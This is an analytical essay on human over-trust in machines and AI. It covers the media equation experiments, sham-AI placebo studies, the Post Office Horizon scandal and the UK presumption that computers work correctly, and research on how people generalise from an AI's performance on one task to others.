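Being polite to a machine is very different from believing it can do something. In 1996, Nass, Reeves and their colleague Glenn Leshner published an experiment that comes closer to testing that belief. According to Griffin's textbook chapter *The Media Equation*, named after the book, everyone watched the same two tapes, one of news items and one of scenes from comedies. Half the viewers watched both tapes on a set labelled "News and Entertainment Television". The rest watched the news on a set labelled "News Television" and the comedies on another labelled "Entertainment Television".

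Viewers of the specialist sets found the news more interesting, important, informative and disturbing, and the comedies more relaxing and somewhat funnier. They even thought the picture was clearer and the colour better. A label on a television set is no evidence of any of this, so they had no good reason to give higher ratings.

The specialist group used two television sets and the other group one, which may explain part of the result. In a later experiment, *Switching channels* (Leshner, Reeves and Nass, 1998), people who watched news on four channels rated the picture more highly than people who watched on one, so the second set may have contributed to the higher picture ratings in 1996. The later experiment still repeated the main finding, with people rating news from a specialist channel above identical news from a general one. A specialist label is better evidence about the news when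 it describes a channel, because a news channel, unlike a television set, chooses its own stories.

The closest thing to an independent follow-up is Koh and Sundar's (2010) *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media*, an experiment in which 140 people used online wine shops. They placed more trust in the website, its recommendation program and the product descriptions when the program was a specialist. In *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents*, with 124 people, Koh and Sundar varied the specialisation of the program, the site and the computer separately. All three affected trust and how long people took to decide, partly in combination. A specialist wine shop might well have more expertise in wine, so some of this trust would be reasonable outside the laboratory. Trust in a specialist computer is harder to justify,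 because that case is closer to the television.

The television experiment shows that a label can make people expect quality, but not whether they were thinking of the set as a kind of person. An early account from the Stanford University News Service explains the result by a norm about people, that a jack of all trades is master of none. But people believe the same of tools, since a bread knife cuts bread better than a pocket knife with twelve attachments. A viewer who applies that belief to televisions is treating the set as an appliance.

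### From manners to competence

The politeness experiment does not show that people who treat computers as people also credit them with human abilities. The adjectives students rated did include "competent" and "accurate", and students gave higher ratings when they answered on the computer that had taught them. But Reeves and Nass interpreted those ratings as white lies. On their interpretation, students who privately thought the computer deserved about 4.5 gave it 5.6 when answering on it, so the higher ratings overstated what students believed.

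Social rules can also lower people's opinion of a machine. The Stanford account mentions that people disliked and distrusted a computer more when its voice praised its own work. A second voice that criticised the first seemed smarter but less friendly, much as harsh reviewers often seem clever. Griffin describes an experiment in which two computers gave the same advice on surviving in a desert, one confidently ("You should definitely rate the flashlight higher") and the other hesitantly. Students with dominant personalities were more attracted to the confident machine, both socially and intellectually, and submissive students to the hesitant one. If acting like a person simply made a machine seem competent, both groups should have preferred the confident one.

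People can like a computer more while believing it less. Nass found that people thought a flattering computer had done a better job than a critical one, but comparison with criticism favors flattery. In 2010, Eun-Ju Lee compared flattery with neutral comments instead. People liked the flattering computer more, but they became more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. Gambino and colleagues cite Lee's work among the findings that qualify the theory.

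Some social rules do lead to unwarranted beliefs about competence. Gambino and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated a computer with a female voice as more expert on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more knowledgeable about computers. The voice was no evidence of either kind of knowledge. In a 2008 study by Gong, which they also cite, people judged a figure on a screen to be more competent and trustworthy the more human-like it looked. In both studies, people drew a specific conclusion from a specific cue, and their conclusion changed with the cue.

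One of Nass's experiments is hard to reconcile with the idea that people credit computers with competence because they see them as people. Two groups took lessons from a computer, and the researchers told one group that they were really working with the programmers. That group rated the tutor as less competent and less friendly. The wording on the screen also differed ("I" for the programmers, "this computer" for the machine), so the cause is uncertain. But if the description caused the difference, people rated the tutor higher when they thought of it as a machine than when they thought of the programmers behind it.

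### Which sense of "unconscious"

The best-supported claim is that people respond socially to machines without deliberating. The politeness experiment adds little support, since participants could take as long as they liked over their ratings. The support comes from Lee's flattery experiment, in which suspicion of the flattering computer disappeared among participants who had to do a second task at the same time. This fits Reeves and Nass's prediction that seeing a machine as a machine takes effort. (Heyselaar quotes the passage about effort as if it described anthropomorphic responses, but in the book it describes treating media as tools.) Lee's result also suggests that busy people are more vulnerable to a pleasant machine's mistakes, because doubt requires attention. Many other experiments cannot be used to test the claim. Gambino and colleagues point out that the studies that failed to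 find social responses never established whether their participants were acting mindlessly, and some may have stopped to think.

Reeves and Nass mainly had in mind that people deny treating computers socially, but the evidence for this denial is weaker than their confidence suggests. It depends on a politeness effect that has not held up. Each student rated the tutor only once, so nobody knows which students had been polite. Those who answered on the other computer were presumably telling the truth when they denied it. Students also had a reason to answer "no", since experienced computer users would probably be reluctant to admit being polite to a machine.

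None of the students guessed that the study was about politeness. But they reported this from memory at the end, rather than thinking aloud while they gave their ratings. When the researchers suggested politeness to them, the students rejected the idea outright, which looks more like denial than failure to notice.

There is less evidence on whether assumptions about competence in particular are unconscious. Reeves and Nass remark that no viewer thinks a television set can affect the programmes it shows. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that the viewers were unaware of the label's influence or would have denied it. A person can know that a label doesn't change the news and still admit, when asked, that "News Television" made them expect something better.

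## Expecting accuracy because it is a machine

The words "computer" and "AI" may raise expectations, much as the label "News Television" did on the front of a set. People who know they are using a machine may expect accuracy precisely because they think it lacks human failings, such as getting tired or having favourites.

### Two beliefs about machines

In 2008, S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, used the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that a result is accurate, objective and consistent because a machine produced it. In 2002, the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues proposed that people have a "perfect automation schema", a belief that automation hardly ever makes mistakes.

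The machine heuristic is the belief that machines have traits such as impartiality and consistency, while the perfect automation schema is a belief about how often they err. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy is impartial and consistent, but every reading is wrong. Mistakes should also affect the two beliefs differently. A few errors refute the belief that a machine hardly ever errs, but someone who values a machine for its impartiality can tolerate some errors that don't come from bias.

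Dzindolet's group proposed the schema to explain a puzzling result in their own data. In three experiments, nearly 275 students did a visual detection task with help from an automated aid or another person. The students said they expected more of the automated aid, but they were more likely to disregard it when it could have helped them. If people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, they may give up on it after errors they would forgive in a person. This is one proposed source of algorithm aversion.

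Researchers measure the machine heuristic by asking people how much they agree with statements about machines in general, then checking whether their answers predict their behavior. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim (2019) had 160 people book a flight through an agent that appeared to be either a machine or a human. People who believed strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy were more willing than others to give the machine their credit card details, but no more willing to give them to the human. If they had been more trusting in general, they would have been more willing to give their details to both.

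Stephanie Merritt and colleagues (2015) wrote a questionnaire to measure the perfect automation schema. It has two scales, one for high expectations and one for all-or-none thinking, the idea that a system either works or doesn't. Scores on the two were only weakly related, and only all-or-none thinking predicted how far people's trust fell after an aid made errors. High expectations and intolerance of error therefore look like separate beliefs.

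Anyone who has used calculators and cash machines for decades has good evidence that many machines are accurate at what they do, so agreeing that machines are accurate isn't necessarily a mistake. To find out how much accuracy people expect without such evidence, researchers need a machine with no competence at all.

### An AI that does nothing

In a sham AI experiment, researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when none is. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) took the idea from medical trials, in which some patients get a pill with no active ingredient.

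The researchers recruited 369 people online for their first experiment and analysed the results of 255, leaving out those who had misunderstood the instructions, solved almost nothing or rushed. Each person had to unscramble 20 words, with 45 seconds for each. One group knew that it had no assistance. The researchers told a second group that the puzzles would get harder after right answers and easier after a run of wrong ones, and a third that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. The webcam was on, but the program recorded nothing, and everyone got the same 20 words in random order.

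People in the second group expected to perform better than people in the unassisted group expected to, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. Both effects were fairly small (r = 0.24 and 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). The webcam description sounds more impressive, but it did not significantly raise either rating. Kosch and colleagues say in their introduction that both descriptions raised expectations, but their statistics support this for only one. Neither description improved performance, and all three groups solved between 68% and 71% of the puzzles.

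People who had been told that the puzzles would adapt also tended to say afterwards that they had. The second group could have checked, since they knew when they had made an error and could see whether the next word was easier. Kosch and colleagues conclude that participants did not check, and compare this to automation bias. But participants may have checked and been misled, because a random order can look somewhat like the adaptation the researchers had described. If longer words were harder, as the researchers intended, most errors came on long words, and a word picked at random after a long one is usually shorter. Easy words would likewise tend to be followed by harder ones.

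The second experiment used only the webcam story, and each person worked on 40 puzzles with the sham AI and 40 without it. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. This time people expected to do better with the AI, predicting on average that they would solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it (d = 0.32, about a third of a standard deviation). They actually solved about 24 in both cases, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by nearly eight to one. Their forecast for the sham AI was almost exactly right, while their forecast for working alone was too low. Either forecast could be right by luck, so their belief about the AI shows in the gap between the two.

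Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected a bigger improvement from using the AI, compared with working alone, did somewhat better with it (r = 0.28). They treat this as partial support for a real placebo effect on performance. But practice could produce the same pattern. People predicted how well they would do just before each set of puzzles, so those who used the AI second may have expected to improve with practice, and then improved.

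It is debatable how unjustified this expectation was. The researchers had told people that the system would adjust the puzzles to optimise their performance, and had given a scientific explanation of how, so it was reasonable to believe them. It is more telling that after 40 puzzles with no help at all, people still rated their performance higher with the AI than without it, though they rated both lower than they had expected.

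### An AI said to do harm

In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told some participants that the AI would make them perform worse. They tested 66 people in a laboratory and analysed the data from 64. A letter appeared on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and the participant pressed a key to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it was. Everyone did this 200 times with an AI supposedly on and 200 times with it supposedly off. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let the AI measure their stress and adjust the pace.

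About half the participants read that the system was cutting-edge and reliable, and had improved earlier users' performance. The others read that it was untested, unreliable and risky, and had made users perform worse and feel more stressed. Averaged over estimates from before and after the task, people expected about 142 right answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it (d = 0.53). These estimates did not detectably differ between the two groups. The researchers use the term "AI performance bias" for the expectation that AI will help regardless of how it is described.

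Expected and actual scores, as percentages of the puzzles or letters, compare like this:

| | Expected with sham AI | Expected without | Actual with sham AI | Actual without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kosch and colleagues, second experiment** | 61% | 53% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| **Kloft and colleagues** | 71% | 65% | 90.1% | 89.4% |

With only about 32 people per description, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the warning. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether people would do better with the AI. Before the task, the average answer estimated by Kloft and colleagues' statistical model was about 0.6 points above neutral for people who had read the bad description and 0.8 for the others. After the task, the averages were about neutral and 0.7 points above it. This difference is too uncertain to rely on, but it is what one would expect if the warning did little at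 first and made people less impressed once they had used the system.

Kloft and colleagues then repeated the expectation questions online with 90 people, all of whom read the negative description of the AI. Of these, 46 had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing, while the other 44 could continue whatever they answered. The second group expected about 20 more right answers with the AI than without it. The first group expected about three more, which was not distinguishable from zero, though they still expected to be faster. Careless reading therefore explains a good part of the optimism. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, is right to say in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that telling people a program doesn't work won't make them "AI doomers", but making sure they understood the warning did remove their belief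 that they would get more answers right.

Participants also explained their expectations in writing. One generalised from other AI systems, writing that AI models enhance people's performance, so "I have no doubt that this one will do the same". Another expected help because the AI "will be programmed to do the task, and I am not". This participant was reasoning from the kind of thing an AI is, which is close to the machine heuristic. About a third of the explanations of expected performance expressed uncertainty, and only four of the 90 were hostile to the AI.

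The boost in performance in the university's title was tiny. People answered in 604 milliseconds on average with the sham AI and 611 without it (d = 0.12), and their accuracy was 0.7 percentage points higher with it. Practice made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

Kloft and colleagues also fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answers. The results suggested that people gathered evidence faster with the sham AI and waited for slightly more of it, perhaps because they felt more confident. The effect did not depend on whether people said they had believed in the AI, which counts against the theory that belief caused it. But the researchers asked about belief only after revealing the deception, when some people may have exaggerated their suspicions.

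In both papers, people expected more from a sham AI, but the papers differ on whether it changed their performance. Kosch and Welsch worked on both, so neither paper independently confirms the other. The result also failed to replicate within the first paper, where the webcam story raised expectations significantly in only one of two experiments. The effect was clearer in people who could compare working with and without the AI, perhaps because they noticed the contrast more or because they could guess what the researchers were looking for. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for Kloft's participants who had read the negative description, because anyone trying to please the researchers would have predicted a worse score.

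### Following advice and believing prophecies

People lose nothing by giving an optimistic answer on a questionnaire, but in an experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), reported in *Trust and reliance on AI*, participants' decisions affected their earnings. They received advice in an uncertain situation, and merely knowing that it came from an AI led them to follow it even when it contradicted the information they had and their own assessment. This often left them worse off, and it harmed other people who had no say.

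Following advice that contradicts one's own assessment can be sensible. Suppose a person thinks an investment has a 60% chance of paying off, and an adviser who is right about 80% of such investments expects it to fail. If the adviser's errors are unrelated to the person's, the chance that it pays off falls to about 27%, so the person should follow the advice. But this calculation depends on knowing the adviser's accuracy, which the person cannot learn from the label "AI". Someone who follows advice because of the label is only assuming that it is accurate. Klingbeil and colleagues found that the label itself increased people's reliance on advice, which is therefore better evidence of an unwarranted assumption than a count of how often people change their minds.

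Belief in machines may also be part of a general readiness to believe predictions. For *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a master's thesis at MIT, Eunhae Lee (2024) had 238 people fill in questionnaires on astrology and personality and play a simulated investment game. Each person then received three invented predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on astrology, personality psychology and an AI's analysis of their play, and rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal each one was. Half the participants received favourable predictions and half unfavourable.

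People who believed the astrology and personality predictions more also tended to believe the AI's predictions more. Belief in the paranormal and a favourable attitude to AI were both associated with higher ratings, but whether people tended to think intuitively or analytically made no significant difference. Lee calls this pattern "rational superstition", meaning irrational trust in a system because it seems rational.

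The correlation also has simpler explanations. Some people give high ratings to everything. Favourable predictions also got higher ratings than unfavourable ones, and each participant received either good news from all three sources or bad news from all three, which alone would make the ratings rise and fall together. Participants also had the most reason to believe the AI's prediction, because it was supposedly based on how they had invested in the game, and a birth date has no bearing on that. Still, the study suggests that people can believe an AI's prediction without having any special idea about machines. Some may accept it for the same reasons they accept a horoscope, including that it is flattering.

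### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The rule became notorious because of Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as their own businesses, had to cover any shortfall in the accounts. In *Computer says guilty*, the legal commentator David Allen Green (2023) explains that a court would accept a shortfall in the computer's records as evidence of a real one unless the defendant could show that the computer had malfunctioned.

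The law used to put this burden on the other side. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document could be used as evidence of the facts in it only if it was shown that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises on reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. Parliament did so in 1999, and since 2000 courts have relied on a common law presumption that they had long applied to mechanical instruments.

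The Post Office had asked for this in a 1995 Law Commission consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. Its criminal law division called section 69 "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and argued that courts should presume machines to be in working order and leave the defence to argue otherwise.

A subpostmaster could hardly do that, because the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that built Horizon, held the evidence of faults, while the defendant had only a terminal in a shop. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. The Court of Appeal did not quash her conviction until 2021. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office also threatened subpostmasters with prosecution to make them cover shortfalls that did not exist.

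Before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or their staff a year. Computer Weekly puts the later increase at 766%, which implies about 52 a year. In December 2019, the High Court found that computer errors had caused shortfalls that the Post Office had blamed on subpostmasters. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024, after a television drama made the scandal widely known.

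The increase in convictions does not show how much the presumption contributed, because the law changed at almost the same time as the faulty software arrived. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its writer knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. The technology news site DIGIT reported the government's view that the injustice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

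A presumption can do harm even if nobody cites it, because prosecutors who don't expect to have to prove that a system works have little reason to investigate it. But section 69 was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In 1993, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence as proof that a shop's tills were working, so the Post Office could presumably have found somebody to testify that Horizon worked.

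Cases involving Capture, the branch software that came before Horizon, support the same point. In a Lords debate published in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, described Capture as a faulty program that relied on corrupted floppy disks. He thought there were fewer than 30 such cases and said the Post Office was opposing the first to reach the Court of Appeal. Prosecutions based on Capture in the 1990s would have taken place while section 69 was still in force, so if those convictions were wrong, the older rule did not prevent them.

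In a guest article for the Bar Council, which represents barristers, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby connects the presumption with the intuition that machines which do such impressive things must be reliable, so questioning them in court seems a waste of time. This is the machine heuristic applied to evidence. But the presumption also has a practical defence, since most computer records that reach a court are probably right and proving each one would be slow. It decides who must produce evidence, and need not express a belief about computers.

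Even so, a system that is right about most records can still be unreliable about the ones that lead to a prosecution. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, and the software wrongly shows a serious shortfall at one in 1,000 of them each year. It is then right about 99.9% of branches but produces ten false shortfalls a year. If there are also six real thefts a year, the same as the number of convictions before Horizon, and the software detects them all, ten of the 16 shortfalls it reports are false. These numbers are invented, but most reported shortfalls will be false whenever real thefts are rarer than errors. A sudden rise in the number of apparent thieves was therefore itself a reason to doubt the software.

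### Where reform stands

From January to April 2025, the government asked for evidence on the presumption. It proposed that any reform cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. The proposal would also exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result.

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. A milder version, which she proposed on 10 March, would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservative opposition, said the need to remove the presumption was "now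 clear". Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited the minister's own comparison with other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal tests. He pointed out that the criminal courts in both countries still function.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to deal with the problem through court rules. Arbuthnot accepted this with some reluctance, saying the decision left in place "the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable when it often isn't. Baroness Kidron asked how a person accused because of a computer fault could make a case without access to the system, a difficulty the subpostmasters faced.

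The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, considered a draft at its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). Members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They approved an adjusted draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft aimed to make parties comply with existing laws on hearsay and on machine output that depends on information from a person, which is narrower than abolishing the presumption. At its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), the committee signed a new set of rules, most of which came into force on 5 October, but the minutes do not mention computer evidence. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force at the end of 2026.

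AI makes the wording of the presumption harder to defend. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the government's call for evidence, points out that police and courts now use systems whose outputs are probabilities, for instance to identify suspects. Such a system can work as its makers intended and still sometimes name the wrong person. A court that presumed it was "operating correctly" would still not know how often its matches are right, and a defendant who looked for a malfunction might find none.

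## Generalising from one success to other tasks

Many users have some experience of the system they trust, and its past results are a much better basis for trust than the mere fact that it is a machine. But a success is evidence of competence at a particular task. Someone who watches an AI solve a difficult integral and then trusts it to add up a restaurant bill is assuming that anything able to do the first can do the second, which is nearly always true of people but may not be true of AI.

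### Why hard successes predict easy ones

People learn most subjects in order, so hardly anyone reaches calculus without learning to add. They also notice their own weaknesses and work on them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on human abilities that AI lacks, gives the example of a student who procrastinates but works twice as hard after getting a D. A language model learns from the mixture of text and exercises its developers supply, so it can be good at advanced parts of a subject but unreliable at some basic ones. The paper concludes that people's intuitions about how AI generalises are "dramatically off the mark".

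An invented example shows how much an observer can learn from one success. Suppose a new colleague's ability in mathematics is either high or low, with equal odds. A colleague with high ability passes a hard task with probability 0.8 and an easy one with probability 0.99. For a colleague with low ability, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. Before seeing any work, the observer should expect the colleague to pass an easy task with probability

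0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.795, or about 0.80.

The colleague then passes a hard task. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability of high ability rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89,

and the chance of passing an easy task rises to

0.89 × 0.99 + 0.11 × 0.6 = 0.95.

The same arithmetic covers the other possible results:

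| First result | Chance of high ability | Chance of passing an easy task next | Chance of passing a hard task next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| Passes a hard task | 89% | 95% | 72% |
| Fails a hard task | 18% | 67% | 23% |
| Passes an easy task | 62% | 84% | 54% |
| Fails an easy task | 2% | 61% | 12% |

Most people pass easy tasks, so a pass is weak evidence of ability. A failure on an easy task is the most informative result, because a capable colleague fails only once in a hundred attempts.

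All these revisions assume that both tasks depend on the same ability. If a system's ability at hard tasks is unrelated to its ability at easy ones, success at a hard task should leave the expected chance of success at an easy one at 0.80. An observer who thinks shared and unrelated abilities are equally likely should expect about 0.87, halfway between the two estimates.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls it a fallacy of composition to infer broad competence from an AI's strong performance on a narrow task, and gives the example of relying on a companion chatbot in a mental health crisis. The inference is a mistake only to the extent that the abilities are less related than the person assumes. Success on a hard task, like fluency, can be a fair guide when comparing systems. But a user who already knows that a model is good learns little from seeing it solve one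 integral correctly, and mainly needs to find its weak spots.

Those weak spots can be hard to find. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes the failures of AI systems as local and opaque, since a small change in how a question is phrased or formatted can turn a right answer into a wrong one. "Jagged", now the usual word for this unevenness, comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

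### Expecting one general ability

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied whether people think of an AI as having one ability or several. In January 2023 they recruited 203 people in the United States to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants guessed their own score and that of either another person or "an AI system". Two-thirds of them saw the real scores before the next set.

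Kelly and colleagues analysed the guesses with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It explains a score by two hidden numbers, the ability *a* of the person taking the test and the difficulty *d* of the questions. The larger *a* − *d* is, the more questions the person should get right, apart from random variation. Given enough scores, a computer can estimate the abilities and difficulties that best account for them. The researchers applied the method to guesses as well as real scores, so they could also estimate how able each participant thought the AI was and how difficult they thought the questions were for it.

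They fitted the model once with a single perceived ability and once with a separate one for each of the four topics, then compared how well the two versions predicted each participant's last four guesses. The version with separate abilities predicted better for both AI and other people, so participants noticed that an AI could be better at one topic than another. But the four perceived abilities were much more strongly correlated for the AI than for a person, even among participants who had been seeing the real scores. The AI's actual scores varied between topics about as much as people's did.

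These correlations come from comparing participants with each other, so they could partly reflect general enthusiasm or scepticism about AI, which would affect a person's ratings in every topic. How participants revised their guesses is better evidence of generalising. Those whose AI was weak initially overestimated it on average, but underestimated it at mathematics and video games. After seeing one round of real scores, they lowered their guesses by similar amounts in all four topics, including mathematics and video games. They seem to have concluded that the AI was worse overall than they had thought, without considering how it did in each topic.

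Participants also expected too much of the AI at first. Without feedback, they guessed that it would get 3.0 more questions right out of 12 than they did, and that another person would get 0.8 more. Those who saw real scores adjusted their expectations mostly within the first four to six sets. After 16 sets, they still rated the accurate AI about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Participants' expectation that an AI system has a single general ability may have been more reasonable than it looks. To make the comparison fair, Kelly and colleagues chose AI models topic by topic to match the scores of particular people, which gave the "AI system" a human pattern of strengths. Most single programs might perform more evenly across topics, as participants expected. However, the experiment does show that people kept this expectation even when the scores they saw contradicted it.

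### What people infer from a single answer

Users often have only an answer or two from which to judge a model. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked for the estimate again. They call the link between what people see and what they then expect the "human generalization function". They collected 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 tasks that range from law and literature to logic puzzles.

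For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Learning that a model was right about a television comedy, for instance, did not seem to change what they expected of its arithmetic, so people do not simply assume that a system capable of one thing is capable of everything. The researchers had to use a program to find pairs that would change people's minds. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict the changes fairly well. It rated a pair that changed people's minds above one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions also suggest that wrong answers change people's minds more often than right ones.

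When people did generalise, they sometimes went wrong. After seeing the model Llama 2 correctly calculate the marginal propensity to consume, an economic quantity, they became more confident that it could do a short sum with brackets and minus signs, but it got the sum wrong. Llama 2 also kept track of three football players as they swapped positions, but failed on an almost identical problem.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users soon learn to ask the first model only about arithmetic. The second looks as if it can do all mathematics, so they ask it everything. If users ask ten questions of each kind they think a model can answer, the first model gets all ten right and the second gets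 20 out of 30. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, since the second also gives twice as many right answers.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models by how well their results matched people's expectations. A model scored higher when people were confident about questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong, and the researchers varied how heavily wrong answers counted. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally, but lowest (0.379) when wrong answers counted so heavily that a sensible user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the model. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392 under that weighting. The researchers conclude that people become overconfident in the largest models after short interactions.

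The difference at high stakes is tiny and may be chance, since each score comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The high-stakes score depends almost entirely on how confident people are in a model on the questions it gets wrong, and the figures imply an average confidence a little above 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The score gives almost no credit for making fewer mistakes, which is GPT-4's main advantage. The expectations were also BERT's predictions of what people would think, not the views of people who had used these models. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4's mistakes were about as hard to foresee as those of weaker models. That is still a problem, because people have more reason to use the better model for something important.

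### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) offer a more specific explanation of these mistakes in *Human Learning about AI*. They propose that people judge an AI the same way they judge each other, as in the example of the new colleague. People assume that a single ability determines performance on every task, so they find success on a hard task or failure on an easy one especially revealing. In their view, the mistake is to assume that what is difficult for humans is also difficult for AI, which they call "human projection".

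They needed tasks on which the assumption was false. They gave 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests to people online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, and defined a question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right overall and missed roughly one question in five at every level of difficulty, from questions nearly everybody could answer to those hardly anybody could.

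The researchers then asked 911 other people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of getting particular questions right, and paid a bonus for accurate estimates. The average estimate was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But people estimated about 90% for the easiest questions and 65% for the hardest, when ChatGPT was about equally likely to get any of them right. Difficulty affected estimates about twice as much when people were asked about a randomly chosen person instead of ChatGPT, so participants did not treat the AI entirely like a person.

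Next, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering one difficult question correctly, saw whether it had answered another correctly, and revised their estimate. A success raised their estimates more if the other question was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The researchers' figures imply that a success on one of the hardest questions raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference was only about five points. Participants were always predicting a hard question, so, as Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge, they may partly have generalised from one hard question to another like it. This similarity cannot explain why failing an easy question lowered estimates more than failing a hard one.

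It is reasonable to expect a system to do worse on harder questions if one knows nothing else about it, and participants had no way of knowing that ChatGPT's results on these questions did not vary with difficulty. A further experiment tested whether people could learn such a pattern. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to either humans or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The problems came in two colours. Humans solved 78% of the blue ones and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI, which would solve 72% overall, compared with 66% if the AI were given every problem.

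For some participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers, while for others it was an anonymous "black box". At the end, 34% of those with the human-like AI chose it for both colours, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The best policy was to divide the work, which 55% chose with the human-like AI and 73% with the black box. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, people who assume that an AI finds the same tasks difficult as humans do never settle on dividing the work, because seeing it win at one kind of task convinces them that it must be better at the other. This is too strong a description of their own participants, since more than half divided the work correctly even when the AI seemed human. But the participants had clear colour labels and immediate feedback on every choice, which chatbot users rarely get.

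The same habit can make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed expectant and current parents some mistakes by Dewey, a parenting chatbot that gives mostly good advice. Everyone saw useless answers, but some people saw answers that were closer to the subject. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. People who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust in Dewey, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction, but it is hard to be sure, because two equally useless answers can still be different evidence of how often the system misunderstands questions.

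People also seem to project their own preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had people make economic decisions, such as how much risk to take, and predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, participants' predictions were closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's, and participants tended to predict their own choices. Experience with AI made no detectable difference.

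### Whether people punish easy mistakes more

If easy failures count so heavily against an AI, people should be less willing to pay for one that makes them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a row of three boxes to more complicated ones with forks. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

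Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. This rule makes it best to bid exactly what the chance is worth, since bidding more risks overpaying and bidding less risks missing a good price.

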